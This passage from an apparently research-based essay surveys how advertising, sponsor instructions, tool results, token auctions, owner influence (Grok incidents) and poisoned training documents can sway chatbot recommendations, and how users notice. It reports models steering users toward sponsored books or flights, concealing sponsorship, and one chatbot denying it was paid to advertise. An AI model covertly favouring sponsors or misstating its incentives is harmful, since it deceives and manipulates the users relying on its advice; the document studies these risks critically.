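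But the planted documents taught the models only to break down when the phrase appeared, not to repeat a false claim, prefer a brand or behave differently in ordinary conversations. Hardly anyone else uses the phrase, so the planted documents had no competition, like a web page in a data void. A laptop maker that wanted a model to favour its products would have to compete with thousands of genuine reviews, and the experiment does not show how many documents that would take. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training text, whereas an outsider would have to publish them on the web and hope that the developer collected them and did not filter them out.

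## Whether payment and ownership change what a chatbot recommends

A laptop maker that can't count on getting its text into a model's training could instead buy an advertisement that ends up in the model's input, or pay a provider to instruct the model to favour its laptops. The provider's owner can give similar instructions to favour its own products or opinions without paying anyone.

Experiments show that advertisements and instructions can both change what models recommend. There is much less evidence that anyone is paying to change recommendations in the chatbots most people use. The best-known cases of an owner's influence involve Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and concern politics and Musk himself rather than shopping.

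### Advertisements that the model reads

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how a model responds when it reads an advertisement just before answering. Their paper, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, each model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. In some runs, a real drug advertisement, clearly labeled as paid for, came directly before the case. It described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it.

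In Shryock (2026), *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, the models chose the drug in 35 percent of answers without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it, an increase of about one answer in eight. The advertisement raised the rate from 0 to 100 percent in four combinations of model and case, the extremes among several hundred.

The effect also varied widely between companies. Jeannot (2026), a physician who summarises the paper in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, reports increases of more than 20 points for the three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect, so a model can evidently read an advertisement without favouring the product. The researchers tested the versions available in February 2026, and all three companies have since released newer models.

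When the models explained their choices in their own words, only 29.9 percent of the answers mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models also sounded as confident as before, so a patient would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Answers recommending the advertised drug repeated 52.7 percent of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4 percent for other answers. The models may not have taken these claims from the advertisement, since any recommendation of a drug will mention benefits that its advertisement also mentions. A better comparison would be with answers that recommended the same drug when no advertisement was present.

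The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations between medically acceptable treatments, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but the influence is harder to detect because a doctor who checks the answer will find nothing wrong with it. The patient may still end up with a more expensive drug than necessary, though the researchers did not measure costs, prescriptions or patients' decisions.

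### Whether the test resembles a real product

Omar and colleagues put the advertisement directly into the question. OpenAI describes a different setup for ChatGPT, with separate systems for answers and advertisements and no advertisements near health topics, so the study's results do not contradict OpenAI's account.

These results support OpenAI's decision to keep the two systems apart. Most of these models did not discount an advertisement when it was labeled, though a careful person would. If OpenAI let ChatGPT read the advertisements beside its answers, OpenAI could not rely on a label to keep those answers independent.

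A ChatGPT user can still recreate part of the experiment, for example by sharing an advertisement for a laptop and asking whether the laptop is any good. The model's input then includes the seller's description. The user at least knows that the advertisement is part of the conversation, but may not expect it to affect the answer to a later question about which laptop to buy.

### Paid links in the tools that chatbots use

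Advertisements also reach models through outside tools. Many chatbots can now act as agents, carrying out tasks by calling other software, such as a shop's search engine. They often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. If a student asks an assistant to find a light laptop, for example, the assistant might query a shopping tool and read the list of products it returns before answering. That list contains an advertisement if the tool's operator has put a paid product at the top.

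In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for such advertisements in November 2026. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the 101,363 tool servers they could open without logging in, or 0.57 percent. For 226 of these servers, they confirmed advertisements in the tools' results. Another 159,724 servers required a login, and their users may see advertisements that the researchers could not. The percentage also gives every server equal weight, although one popular shopping tool could matter more than thousands of tools that hardly anyone uses.

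Most of these advertisements were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if the user buys something. The researchers found 2,954 affiliate advertisements on 97 servers, but only 197 sponsored items on 9 servers. An affiliate link does not have to change the recommendation, because an operator could rank laptops honestly and then add its commission code to every link. Sponsored items are the greater concern because they can change which products the model receives and in what order. The researchers could not establish who had inserted about two-fifths of the advertisements, so the true number of sponsored items may be higher.

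The tools often matched advertisements to the request. When the researchers repeated a query, the overlap between the two sets of advertisements was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by 0.40 when they kept the subject and changed only the purpose, for example by asking to buy something online. A student who is ready to buy may therefore see different paid links from one who is only curious.

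Labels were much less common than in the drug experiment. Only 9.3 percent of 6,499 advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9 percent of the links hid their destination. A model can also leave a label out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test how often this happens, because they looked only at what the tools sent, not at what chatbots told users.

A label can make a model less likely to choose a product. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents avoided list items marked "Sponsored". This seems to conflict with the drug study, but the list labels showed only that someone had paid. The drug advertisement had a similar label but also described the drug, and that description may have outweighed the label.

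### Instructions to favour a sponsor

A provider can also tell the model directly which company to favour. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu et al., 2026) examines how models behave when a company's interests conflict with the user's. In one experiment, a chatbot helping a user choose a flight was given instructions that nudged it towards a sponsor's flight, which cost about twice as much. Most of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight. Models can also fail to disclose the sponsorship, according to a summary of the paper by Pouryousef and colleagues.

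Concealment makes a biased recommendation worse. If a chatbot tells a traveller only that a flight is convenient, the traveller doesn't learn the two facts that matter most, that the flight is sponsored and that it costs twice as much as another. A traveller who knew both would probably choose the other flight. On the account of Susser and colleagues, the company that wrote the chatbot's instructions is manipulating the traveller if it means the sponsorship to stay hidden, even if everything the chatbot says about the flight is true.

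*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the four experiments on 12 models. Its central result for GPT-3.5 was within four percentage points of the original. It also found three implementation errors that produced no warning and that the original paper's description did not rule out. Small choices in the setup can therefore affect the exact percentages, which deserve less weight than the general finding.

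In the replication, every model tested stopped favouring the sponsor when the user added a short request for a neutral comparison table. The table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side, so the model would have to misstate a price or recommend something visibly worse to favour the sponsor. A student could, for example, ask for a table of the price, weight and battery life of five laptops. But this defence only helps people who think to ask, and the table could still omit the best laptop.

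The defence does not work when the sponsored product is harmful. If someone in financial trouble asks a chatbot about a loan that will make things worse, comparing it with other bad loans will not help much. *Just Ask for a Table* identifies harmful products as the case that matters for policy, because neither educating users nor comparison websites would solve the problem.

Instructions can affect how a chatbot treats sponsored items without mentioning a sponsor. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research on agents that usually avoided sponsored items, but did so less when the system prompt described them as working for a booking platform. The student's shopping assistant may likewise behave differently if its instructions identify it as working for a shop, even if they don't specify which laptops to promote.

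All of these experiments tested how models respond to instructions written by researchers, so they are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or another large provider has written similar ones. The clearest reported example among real products is still the mental health apps that secretly promoted drugs.

### Selling the words themselves

Payment could also affect an answer without any advertisement or instruction. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), Duetting and co-authors propose an auction in which advertisers pay to change these probabilities. It works as follows:

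1. Each advertiser supplies a language model that writes the kind of text it wants, and makes a bid.
2. Each model calculates its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The auction averages these probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids.
4. The system picks a token using the averaged probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose two laptop makers take part. The first bids 2, and its model gives its brand name a probability of 0.6 as the next word. The second bids 1, and its model gives the same brand name a probability of 0.2. The combined probability is:

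(2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / (2 + 1) = 1.4 / 3 ≈ 0.47

With equal bids, the probability would have been 0.40. If the first company raised its bid to 5, the probability would rise to about 0.53, but no bid could push it above the 0.6 that the company's own model proposed. The paper also analyses a rule that averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and shows that a form of second-price payment can work even though nobody is bidding for a separate advertising space.

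Duetting and co-authors designed the auction mainly for writing advertisements. An airline and a hotel could use it to share one advertisement for a holiday, and readers would know it was an advertisement. The same calculation would be much more troubling in an ordinary answer. If the provider's normal model replaced the second bidder, payment would raise the chance of the brand name from 0.2 to 0.47. The student would see a fluent recommendation, and the provider could label the whole answer as sponsored but could not mark which part was, because the payment would have affected every word a little.

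Token auctions remain a proposal. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented product that runs an open auction for sponsored text inside answers. OpenAI's auction chooses an advertisement to show below the answer. However, Pouryousef and colleagues say that some advertising networks already sell placements inside models' answers, so a company can mix advertising with advice without a token auction.

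### The owner's opinions and interests

An owner can influence its own chatbot without an auction. In 2025, Grok repeatedly behaved in ways that led people to suspect its owner's influence, and xAI or its leaders publicly explained each case.

| Date | What Grok did | Explanation from xAI or its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had added the instruction without approval |
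| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Someone had made an unauthorised change to its prompt |
| Early July 2025 | Posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler | A faulty update, live for 16 hours, had made it echo extremist posts by users |
| July 2025 | Looked up Musk's views before giving its opinion on contested subjects | The model had tried to align itself with the company |
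| November 2025 | Praised Musk extravagantly, for example for his physical fitness | Musk blamed users' "adversarial prompting" |

The February and May cases show that a few lines in a system prompt can substantially change a chatbot's answers. xAI said the May change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. xAI did not name the person responsible, and outsiders have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. But one person could evidently alter a widely used chatbot's political answers overnight, whether or not the company approved.

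In the case involving Musk's views, xAI said nobody had told Grok to look them up. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

If this explanation is right, a chatbot can favour its owner's opinions just because it can identify its owner. This would not be manipulation if manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to stay hidden, but it could affect the user in the same way. Someone who asks for an independent view of a war and gets Musk's view would be misinformed about where the answer came from, unless they read the list of searches. Some users discovered the problem by reading that list.

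People noticed most of these failures quickly because they were conspicuous, such as a chatbot mentioning South Africa in a conversation about baseball. An owner trying to influence people effectively would be more careful, and might only soften criticism in answers about its own conduct. The Grok cases provide little evidence of how often that happens.

They also do not show that chatbots recommend their owners' products. Owners have a reason to want this, and promises about advertising may not rule it out. For example, Anthropic has pledged that Claude will carry no advertisements and no unsolicited product placements from third parties, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. A pledge about third parties does not cover Anthropic's own products, which its published system prompt describes at length. The same gap would matter more at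 a company such as Google or Amazon, whose chatbot could recommend the company's own laptops or shop.

### Audits of ChatGPT's advertisements

Outside researchers Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published the first detailed audit of OpenAI's advertising, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic compositions. They used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or roughly one advertisement for every 35 conversations. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also discusses who sees the advertisements.

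Communicate Online reports in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* that the advertisements were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. They mostly promoted companies rather than individual products, and about 57 percent came from the retail and information sectors. The separation supports the part of OpenAI's promise that anyone can check on screen.

Accounts that represented poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds of receiving one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If that relationship holds across the whole range, an extra $50,000 lowers the odds by about 64% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but warned that their sample was too small to be sure.

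The audit cannot show what caused the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, OpenAI's system may have predicted more clicks there, or the simulated conversations may have differed in a relevant way. Whatever the cause, the pattern complicates the argument that advertising widens access, because even among users who see advertisements, poorer ones may see more.

About 14 percent of ChatGPT's advertisements had no connection to the subject of the prompt, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026). In the categories "Relationships" and "News & Politics", more than half were unrelated. Showing any advertisements in "News & Politics" may conflict with OpenAI's promise to keep them away from politics, though the category may include a lot of news that is not political.

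### What outsiders cannot observe

None of this tests whether advertising changes ChatGPT's answers. An audit of advertisements records only what appears below the answer. To test the answer itself, researchers would have to compare it with what ChatGPT would have said if OpenAI had not sold advertising, which they cannot see.

As an approximation, researchers could compare ChatGPT's answers to the same shopping questions before and after advertisements launched in each country, since OpenAI introduced them at different times. If ChatGPT began to recommend a brand more often when that brand started advertising, and only in the countries where it advertised, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise. But a slant that entered through training would probably appear everywhere at once, including on the ad-free plans, so this comparison would not detect it.

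A chatbot's preference for one brand does not prove that anyone has paid for it. Researchers in Japan and the United States analysed about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When several products were available for the same disease and active ingredient, the models put one particular product first in 97.5 percent of cases on average, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The models also tended to prefer original brands to generics, which could substantially increase drug spending.

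The study was not about advertising, and a model could easily learn to prefer a famous brand from text that mentions it more often. The manufacturer benefits as much as it would from a successful advertising campaign. A chatbot's recommendations can therefore look bought to an auditor when nobody has paid for them. Only a change in the chatbot's preferences, or a document that explains them, would point to payment.

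Influence is even harder to detect when it is rare. Suppose a sponsor has affected one answer in 1,000, and a detector catches 90 percent of those answers but also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8 percent of its warnings would be right. Srivastav and colleagues found this trade-off in their tests of detectors, which either produced too many false alarms or missed rare cases of covert influence.

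Some kinds of payment leave more traces than others. An affiliate link may contain the code of whoever earns the commission, which is how Pouryousef and colleagues could identify so many. They could not confirm that anyone had been paid, however. An instruction to favour a sponsor leaves no trace in the answer except the recommendation. Published system prompts can help reveal such an instruction if they match the ones in use, but they would not reveal a preference that a company had trained into the model. Investigators would need the company's contracts, its live instructions and its records of what it rewarded in training.

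## Whether users notice the influence and change their choices

To test whether people follow a chatbot's sponsored recommendations, researchers give them a rigged chatbot, record what they choose and then ask whether they noticed anything. A company's records could show that a sponsor paid for a recommendation, but not whether anyone followed it. The most thorough of these experiments had people choose books.

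### Choosing an eBook

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University describe two experiments from January and February 2026. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants believed they would receive the book they picked. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

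Each participant used one of five systems:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top without saying so.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- Open persuasion: the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. It did not have to hide this, but nobody warned the participants.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot had the same task, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
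- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had to persuade people subtly enough that they would not notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of these named books that were sponsored, counting participants who reported no bias or steering as zero.

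| System | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade made the difference, while moving from a search page to a chatbot had no significant effect by itself. The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were when given that instruction. In the drug experiment, however, some models ignored an advertisement they were shown. A model that ignores advertisements may therefore still promote a product when its provider instructs it to.

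Under open persuasion, only 22.3 percent of participants reported any bias. Those who did were usually right, since 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. Compared with search placement, open persuasion changed the choices of at least 39 in every 100 people. Even if all 22 who noticed were among those 39, the choices of about 17 people would have changed without their noticing. The true number is probably higher, because some who noticed may have resisted.

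Concealment roughly halved the detection score, but it also cut the gain over search placement from 39 percentage points to 18. A company that wants to hide its influence may have to accept a weaker effect, though an 18-point gain would still be very valuable to a bookseller.

Under open persuasion, the chatbots wrote 67 more words on average about sponsored books and tied them to the reader's tastes far more often. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, but rarely made outright false claims. Participants were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives, which predicted their choices better than praise did. The researchers did not control which tactics the models used, so they could not establish that the tactics caused the choices. If playing down the alternatives did sway people, that would help explain why so few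 noticed, since an unenthusiastic description does not look like advertising.

### Labels and warnings

With both the label and the warning, the share of participants choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two together may still have had some effect, since the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The comparison is also between groups in the two experiments, which took place about three weeks apart. But even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

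The detection score of 35.1 percent is surprisingly low for people who had read a warning and could see the labels. This may be partly because the question was about bias or steering, and someone can see that a book is sponsored and still think the chatbot described it fairly. The researchers similarly suggest that participants noticed the labels but did not use them to judge the chatbot's recommendations. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

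A label on a sponsored book also does not show how the chatbot has treated the unsponsored ones. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller may discount the praise for it, but has no reason to suspect that the chatbot is underselling the novel below it.

This experiment is the closest published test of anything like OpenAI's sponsored agents, which also promote products in conversation under a label. Unlike the participants, users of a sponsored agent have deliberately clicked on an advertisement and can return to ChatGPT for a comparison. The experiment is less relevant to ChatGPT's ordinary advertisements, because participants had no separate answer to consult.

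### Advertisements woven into replies

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested advertising in conversations that were mostly not about shopping. Its chatbot identified the topic of each conversation, inferred a profile of the user, randomly picked one of ten relevant products and mentioned it in the reply. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, both long since superseded.

The researchers told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants completed tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and others saw ones labelled with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each condition was tested with two models, which made six groups of about 30 people.

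Between 67 and 88 percent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers seem better sourced.

About half of the people who received the label said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. About 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had at first denied being paid to advertise, so a user who asks the chatbot about advertising may get a false answer.

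Before the researchers mentioned advertising, participants rated GPT-4o's replies as more helpful and credible when they contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. Replies with labelled advertisements scored lower than those with unlabelled ones on every quality measured, but still scored higher than advertisement-free replies on helpfulness and credibility. With GPT-3.5, advertising may have made the replies worse. Groups of 30 are too small to establish these differences firmly, but the results do not suggest that people instinctively dislike advertising they have not recognised.

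Participants' comments became much more negative once the survey mentioned advertising. Many called advertising in chatbots manipulative, intrusive or untrustworthy, and some said they felt tricked. Because these comments were not a second set of ratings on the same scale, they do not measure how far each person's opinion fell. Some critics had seen no advertisements and were reacting to the idea. But one objection was to a specific advertisement for the design tool Canva, which the chatbot had worked into a teacher's cover letter as though the teacher used Canva to make classroom materials.

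Tang and colleagues did not measure whether participants bought anything, so their study is mainly evidence about noticing and trust. Its findings are consistent with the brand-choice study by Lin and colleagues, in which people rarely judged altered prompts or answers worse than ordinary ones.

### Noticing, choosing and regretting

These experiments measure different things: whether users notice the influence, whether it changes their choices, and whether they wish they had chosen otherwise after learning about it. A student might notice that a chatbot is pushing a certain laptop and buy it anyway because it is light. Another might never notice, buy the same laptop and be happy with it.

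Shi and colleagues point out that people can miss a manipulative cue, see it but consider it harmless, or see it and resist. Their participants readily objected to an apparent commercial agenda, but were more likely to overlook subtle tactics when concentrating on a task. Most people who saw brand names in Tang and colleagues' experiment seem to have noticed the cue and thought it harmless.

A changed choice is weak evidence of lost autonomy, since honest advice also changes choices. The size of the change still matters because it shows how much money a sponsor could make and how many people the influence could affect.

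Whether users notice the influence bears more directly on their autonomy, at least if influence must be hidden to count as manipulation. But users need to understand the influence well enough to discount it, and they may need to know more than that a sponsor exists. People who saw the label in the eBook experiment knew which books were sponsored but not what the chatbot had left out about the others. On Klenk's account, a careless method of influence can be manipulative even when users are fully aware of it.

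Regret matters because an autonomous choice rests on reasons that people would recognise as their own. The Princeton researchers tried to measure regret by offering participants $1 in place of their book, both before and after revealing the sponsorship. Before the revelation, 30 to 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between systems. Afterwards, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points with chat placement. The 1.2-point fall with search placement was not significant.

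The researchers' conclusion that the chatbots had "generated genuine conviction" is too strong. They reached it because most people who had kept their book still wanted it. But in every group, most people preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost several times as much, so there was little conviction to begin with. A fall of 5 percentage points from about 35% also means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

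A more serious problem is that participants could not swap their book for another. Someone who realised they would have preferred a different novel might still have wanted the sponsored one more than a dollar, and the test would count them as having no regrets. The results for labelled persuasion are also hard to interpret, because these participants had known about the sponsorship all along but were just as likely to change their minds. They may have learned something new from the fuller explanation, or simply disliked hearing that they had taken part in a study of manipulation.

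Susser and colleagues think that hidden influence can wrong someone who would have made the same choice without it, so even a perfect measure of regret would not settle whether users were wronged. The most relevant evidence would come from following the same people through all three stages, to find those who missed the influence and would not stand by their choice once they understood it. Researchers still could not identify exactly who had been swayed, because about a fifth of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

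### Whether tailoring makes influence stronger

Many people fear that chatbots will be especially persuasive because they know so much about their users. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) gives the example of a nurse who tells an employer's chatbot about burnout, a divorce and unpaid bills, then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay. Lachman writes that personalised content is 65 percent more persuasive than messages from people or non-personalised messages from AI.

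Early research gave some support to this concern. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's psychological profiles. Among 1,788 participants, these messages had more influence than unmatched ones. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that the outcomes included both how persuasive people found the messages and how much they were willing to pay or donate. Willingness to pay is better evidence, because people can admire an argument without changing their minds.

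The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 participants had short debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would move towards its position were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent. This means GPT-4 had a 64.4 percent chance of being the more persuasive debater when the two were not equally persuasive.

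This comparison both replaces a person with a machine and gives the machine personal information, so isolating the value of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The paper originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). In the corrected estimate, personal information raised the odds by 48.7 percent (P = 0.07), with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2.9 percent reduction to a 127.6 percent increase. The data are therefore consistent with a very large benefit or none at all.

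Lachman's figure may be a rounded version of the 64.4 percent. If so, it is wrong, because the 64.4 percent is how often GPT-4 beat human debaters. It does not measure how much more persuasive GPT-4 was, or compare GPT-4 with an untailored version of itself.

Much larger experiments, done before the contest with elite debaters, found only a small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information: putting people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, training models on personalised conversations, and training a separate model to pick the replies most likely to persuade a particular person. The table compares the average benefit of personalisation with that of other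 changes, in points on a 100-point agreement scale.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to emphasise facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

Using personal information never increased persuasion by more than 1 point, whatever the method or experiment. Emphasising facts and evidence worked about five times as well. Across different styles of argument, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These claims include false ones, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A sponsor might therefore gain more from a chatbot that makes many plausible claims about a laptop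 than from one that has a detailed profile of the buyer.

Findings about political persuasion may not apply to shopping, however. A student's bad back is irrelevant to most political questions but is a good reason to buy a light laptop. In the eBook experiment, participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot linked it more closely to their tastes. This is only a correlation, but a recommendation that ignored people's tastes would be of little use. Personal information may matter more when it bears on what someone should choose than when it only helps a chatbot make its argument more appealing.

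### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested tailoring in conversations closer to ordinary chatbot use. In their study, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked for advice about careers, money, privacy, health or relationships. Participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their background, personality and values. They then rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten rounds and rated their agreement again.

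Some participants talked to chatbots with a hidden aim, and others to chatbots without one. A harmful commercial aim, for example, was to steer people towards spending money and sponsored options, while the beneficial version was to point out cheaper alternatives. The chatbots with a hidden aim used tactics such as flattery, guilt, false urgency and appeals to popularity, and half of them also received the participant's questionnaire answers.

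Chatbots with harmful aims moved beliefs in the intended direction by 9.7 points without personal information and 10.4 points with it, a difference that was far from significant. Human raters judged a sample of the personalised conversations to be clearly more personal than the others, so the chatbots had evidently used the information. But the study was too small to detect a benefit as small as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, and its results are compatible with an effect of several points in either direction.

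Chatbots with beneficial aims hardly changed people's beliefs. Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but they also offer the simpler explanation that people may already have agreed with the beneficial statements, which left less room for change. For example, most people probably need little persuading that a cheaper option is worth considering. So the result does not mean that harmful arguments are inherently more persuasive.

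The finding about hidden aims is more useful here than the comparison between good and bad aims. GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs on ordinary questions by about 10 points without using a personal profile. A smaller repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced changes of similar overall size. However, the researchers measured beliefs, not actions, and someone who becomes more favourable to spending money may still not buy anything.

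### The impression of tailoring

A chatbot's answer can also seem tailored to a user when it isn't. The autonomy argument depends on users believing that an answer is meant for them, whether or not it is. Researchers could test the effect of this belief alone by giving everyone the same generic answer and telling only half the participants that it was written for them.

Researchers outside AI have run similar tests. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* reports a randomised trial in which the treatment had no active ingredient to tailor, so only the description could have increased the effect. *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment* describes work by Webb and co-authors, who found that telling people whether a health message was standard or personal could change how much they expected to benefit from it and how they behaved. A chatbot's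 "based on what you've told me" could plausibly have a similar effect, but people may trust a health programme for reasons that do not apply to a shopping assistant.

No published chatbot experiment appears to have isolated the impression in this way. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) comes nearest. It asked 407 people in Britain about a fictional city's flood defences. Participants read experts' advice to set aside a budget for risks, then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Every version used the same arguments, but one said it would explain them based on the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and added suitable analogies. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis.

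Tailoring the neutral chatbot made it less persuasive. On a 100-point scale, the tailored version lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the plain version did. A chatbot that was both tailored and warm was about as persuasive as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may have seemed out of place from a neutral chatbot, or that the analogies may have distracted people from the arguments.

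The analogies matched people's backgrounds and made the answers about 21 words longer, so the study did not test the impression entirely on its own. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a personal touch automatically makes a chatbot more convincing. The analogies also made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot. Because the scenario had no right answer, these reversals show how readily people deferred to the chatbot but don't show that they decided badly.

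In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of the two experiments. The paper suggests that people notice when a message does not fit them and find it less relevant. This too differs from the impression alone, since readers may realize from a mismatched message that nobody wrote it for them.

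Researchers also use "personalisation" to mean different things, which may partly explain why their results conflict. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, distinguishes adapting a chatbot's manner to someone's personality from adapting the framing of its arguments to their background and values. A third kind is recommending a different product because it suits the person better. This is the most useful kind for a student buying a laptop, but it also best hides a sponsor's influence. A chatbot can truthfully say that the sponsored laptop is light enough for a bad back, without mentioning that three cheaper ones are too.

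### Small stakes and single sessions

Most of these studies involved decisions that cost participants nothing. A reader who gets a free novel has little reason to compare it with others and may accept a chatbot's first enthusiastic suggestion. Someone spending $900 on a laptop would probably read reviews and compare prices. The eBook experiment may therefore overstate the effect on expensive purchases, although it may be a fair guide to cheap purchases people make without much thought.

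The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. This gave the chatbot an unusual advantage, because participants could not check whether an unsponsored novel deserved its lukewarm description. But the software chose sponsored books at random. A real company could promote the sponsored products that best suited each customer, which would make the promotion more persuasive and harder to spot.

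The participants were paid volunteers, and it is unclear how this affects the results. People who want to finish quickly may accept whatever the chatbot suggests. But the eBook study recruited only people who had agreed to studies involving deception, and they may have been more suspicious than ordinary shoppers. If so, ordinary shoppers would notice the influence even less.

Studies of single sessions can't show how people's responses change as they get to know a chatbot. In the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political opinions remained a month later. With repeated use, customers who discover one rigged recommendation may distrust the next, while those who have had good advice for a year may stop checking. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues concerned politics, and nobody appears to have tested a shopping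 assistant that gives honest advice for months and then starts to favour a sponsor.

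## What ethical deliberation on design and use should involve

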